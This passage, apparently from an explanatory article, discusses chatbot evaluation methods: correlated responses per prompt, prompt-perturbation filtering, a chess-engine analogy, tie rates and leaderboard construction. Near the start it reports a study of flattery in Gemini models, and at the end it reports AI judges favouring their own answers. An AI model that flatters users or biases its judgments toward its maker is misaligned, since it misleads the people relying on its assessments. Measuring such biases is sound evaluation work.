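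Most of that improvement comes from making three times as many comparisons. Three comparisons on three different prompts would give the tester more information, because results on the same prompt resemble one another. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt, carried only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, or five per prompt. At that level of similarity, even an unlimited number of responses to one prompt would carry only as much information as about six independent ones.

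Rewording a prompt can instead help find versions that produce consistent judgments. In their work on prompt perturbation, Huang and colleagues have GPT-5.2 write several versions of each prompt with the same meaning. A judge compares all the systems on each version. Their software then discards versions with too many contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and fits the ratings to the rest.

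This makes the results more consistent, but it doesn't target ties. A loop in which every system ties with the next does not count as a contradiction, so a prompt on which all systems tie passes the filter. The filter could raise the tie rate by removing versions with conflicting winners and keeping versions with no winner.

### How far does the chess analogy go?

Unbalanced openings reduce draws between chess engines because they give one side an advantage, which the other has to defend against before the engines swap colours. A prompt gives neither system a head start, because both get the same request. Swapping the order of the answers corrects for bias in the judge. It differs from swapping colours because neither system knows which position its answer will take, and neither can exploit or resist the advantage that position gives.

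A hard prompt resembles a difficult chess position that both engines have to play from the same side. As in chess engine testing, though, the tasks should have uncertain outcomes. A one-pawn edge puts a game near the line between a draw and a win. Similarly, a prompt separates two systems best when each has about an even chance of getting it right. If a prompt is too hard, both systems answer badly, just as two engines that swap sides in a very lopsided opening win one game each.

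AI comparisons already have much of the benefit that chess testers get from game pairs. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variation in the judge's scores came from the prompt and 26% from differences between answers to the same prompt. Comparing two answers to one prompt cancels the variation from the prompt, much as playing both sides of an opening cancels its bias. Arena has worked this way from the start, so pairing can't be expected to bring a further threefold saving.

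A closer counterpart to an unbalanced opening would be to have the two systems debate a motion that is easier to argue from one side, then swap sides and debate it again. That would measure debating skill, which is only a small part of what people want from a chatbot.

### Gaps that users may not notice

The main objection to choosing prompts that produce fewer ties is that it changes what the ranking measures. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives an example from December 2025. On general prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 trailed xAI's Grok 4.1 by 5 points (1,460 to 1,465), but on expert prompts it led by 105 (1,545 to 1,440).

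Both results can be right, but few users would notice the larger gap. A lead of 105 points means a score of about 65% on expert prompts. Since only 5.5% of Arena's prompts are expert ones, that advantage adds about 0.8 percentage points, or 6 Elo points, to Opus 4.5's average score over all prompts. The 105-point lead matters to a scientist who asks expert questions all day, but not to someone who wants help with emails.

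The problem is worse if the tester picks prompts based on how the systems' answers differ, because the selection then depends on the systems under test. Boubdir and colleagues warn that their method may under-represent tasks on which systems behave alike. They recommend using it to decide which pairs people should judge first, not which prompts to leave out.

The natural response is to publish both rankings. Arena does this, with an overall list, an Expert list and lists for eight occupational fields such as law and medicine. In July 2026, it added a leaderboard that also accounts for factual accuracy. It has reweighted the votes so that the eight fields count equally, which makes the mix of tasks an explicit choice. But each of the other lists has fewer votes or a narrower purpose than the overall one, and a company can advertise whichever list it leads.

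Publishing two rankings doesn't help if the extra decisive results come from a biased judge. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. That preference can decide close comparisons. When it does, a forced choice would give the judge's maker a false lead, and more comparisons would only make that lead look more certain.
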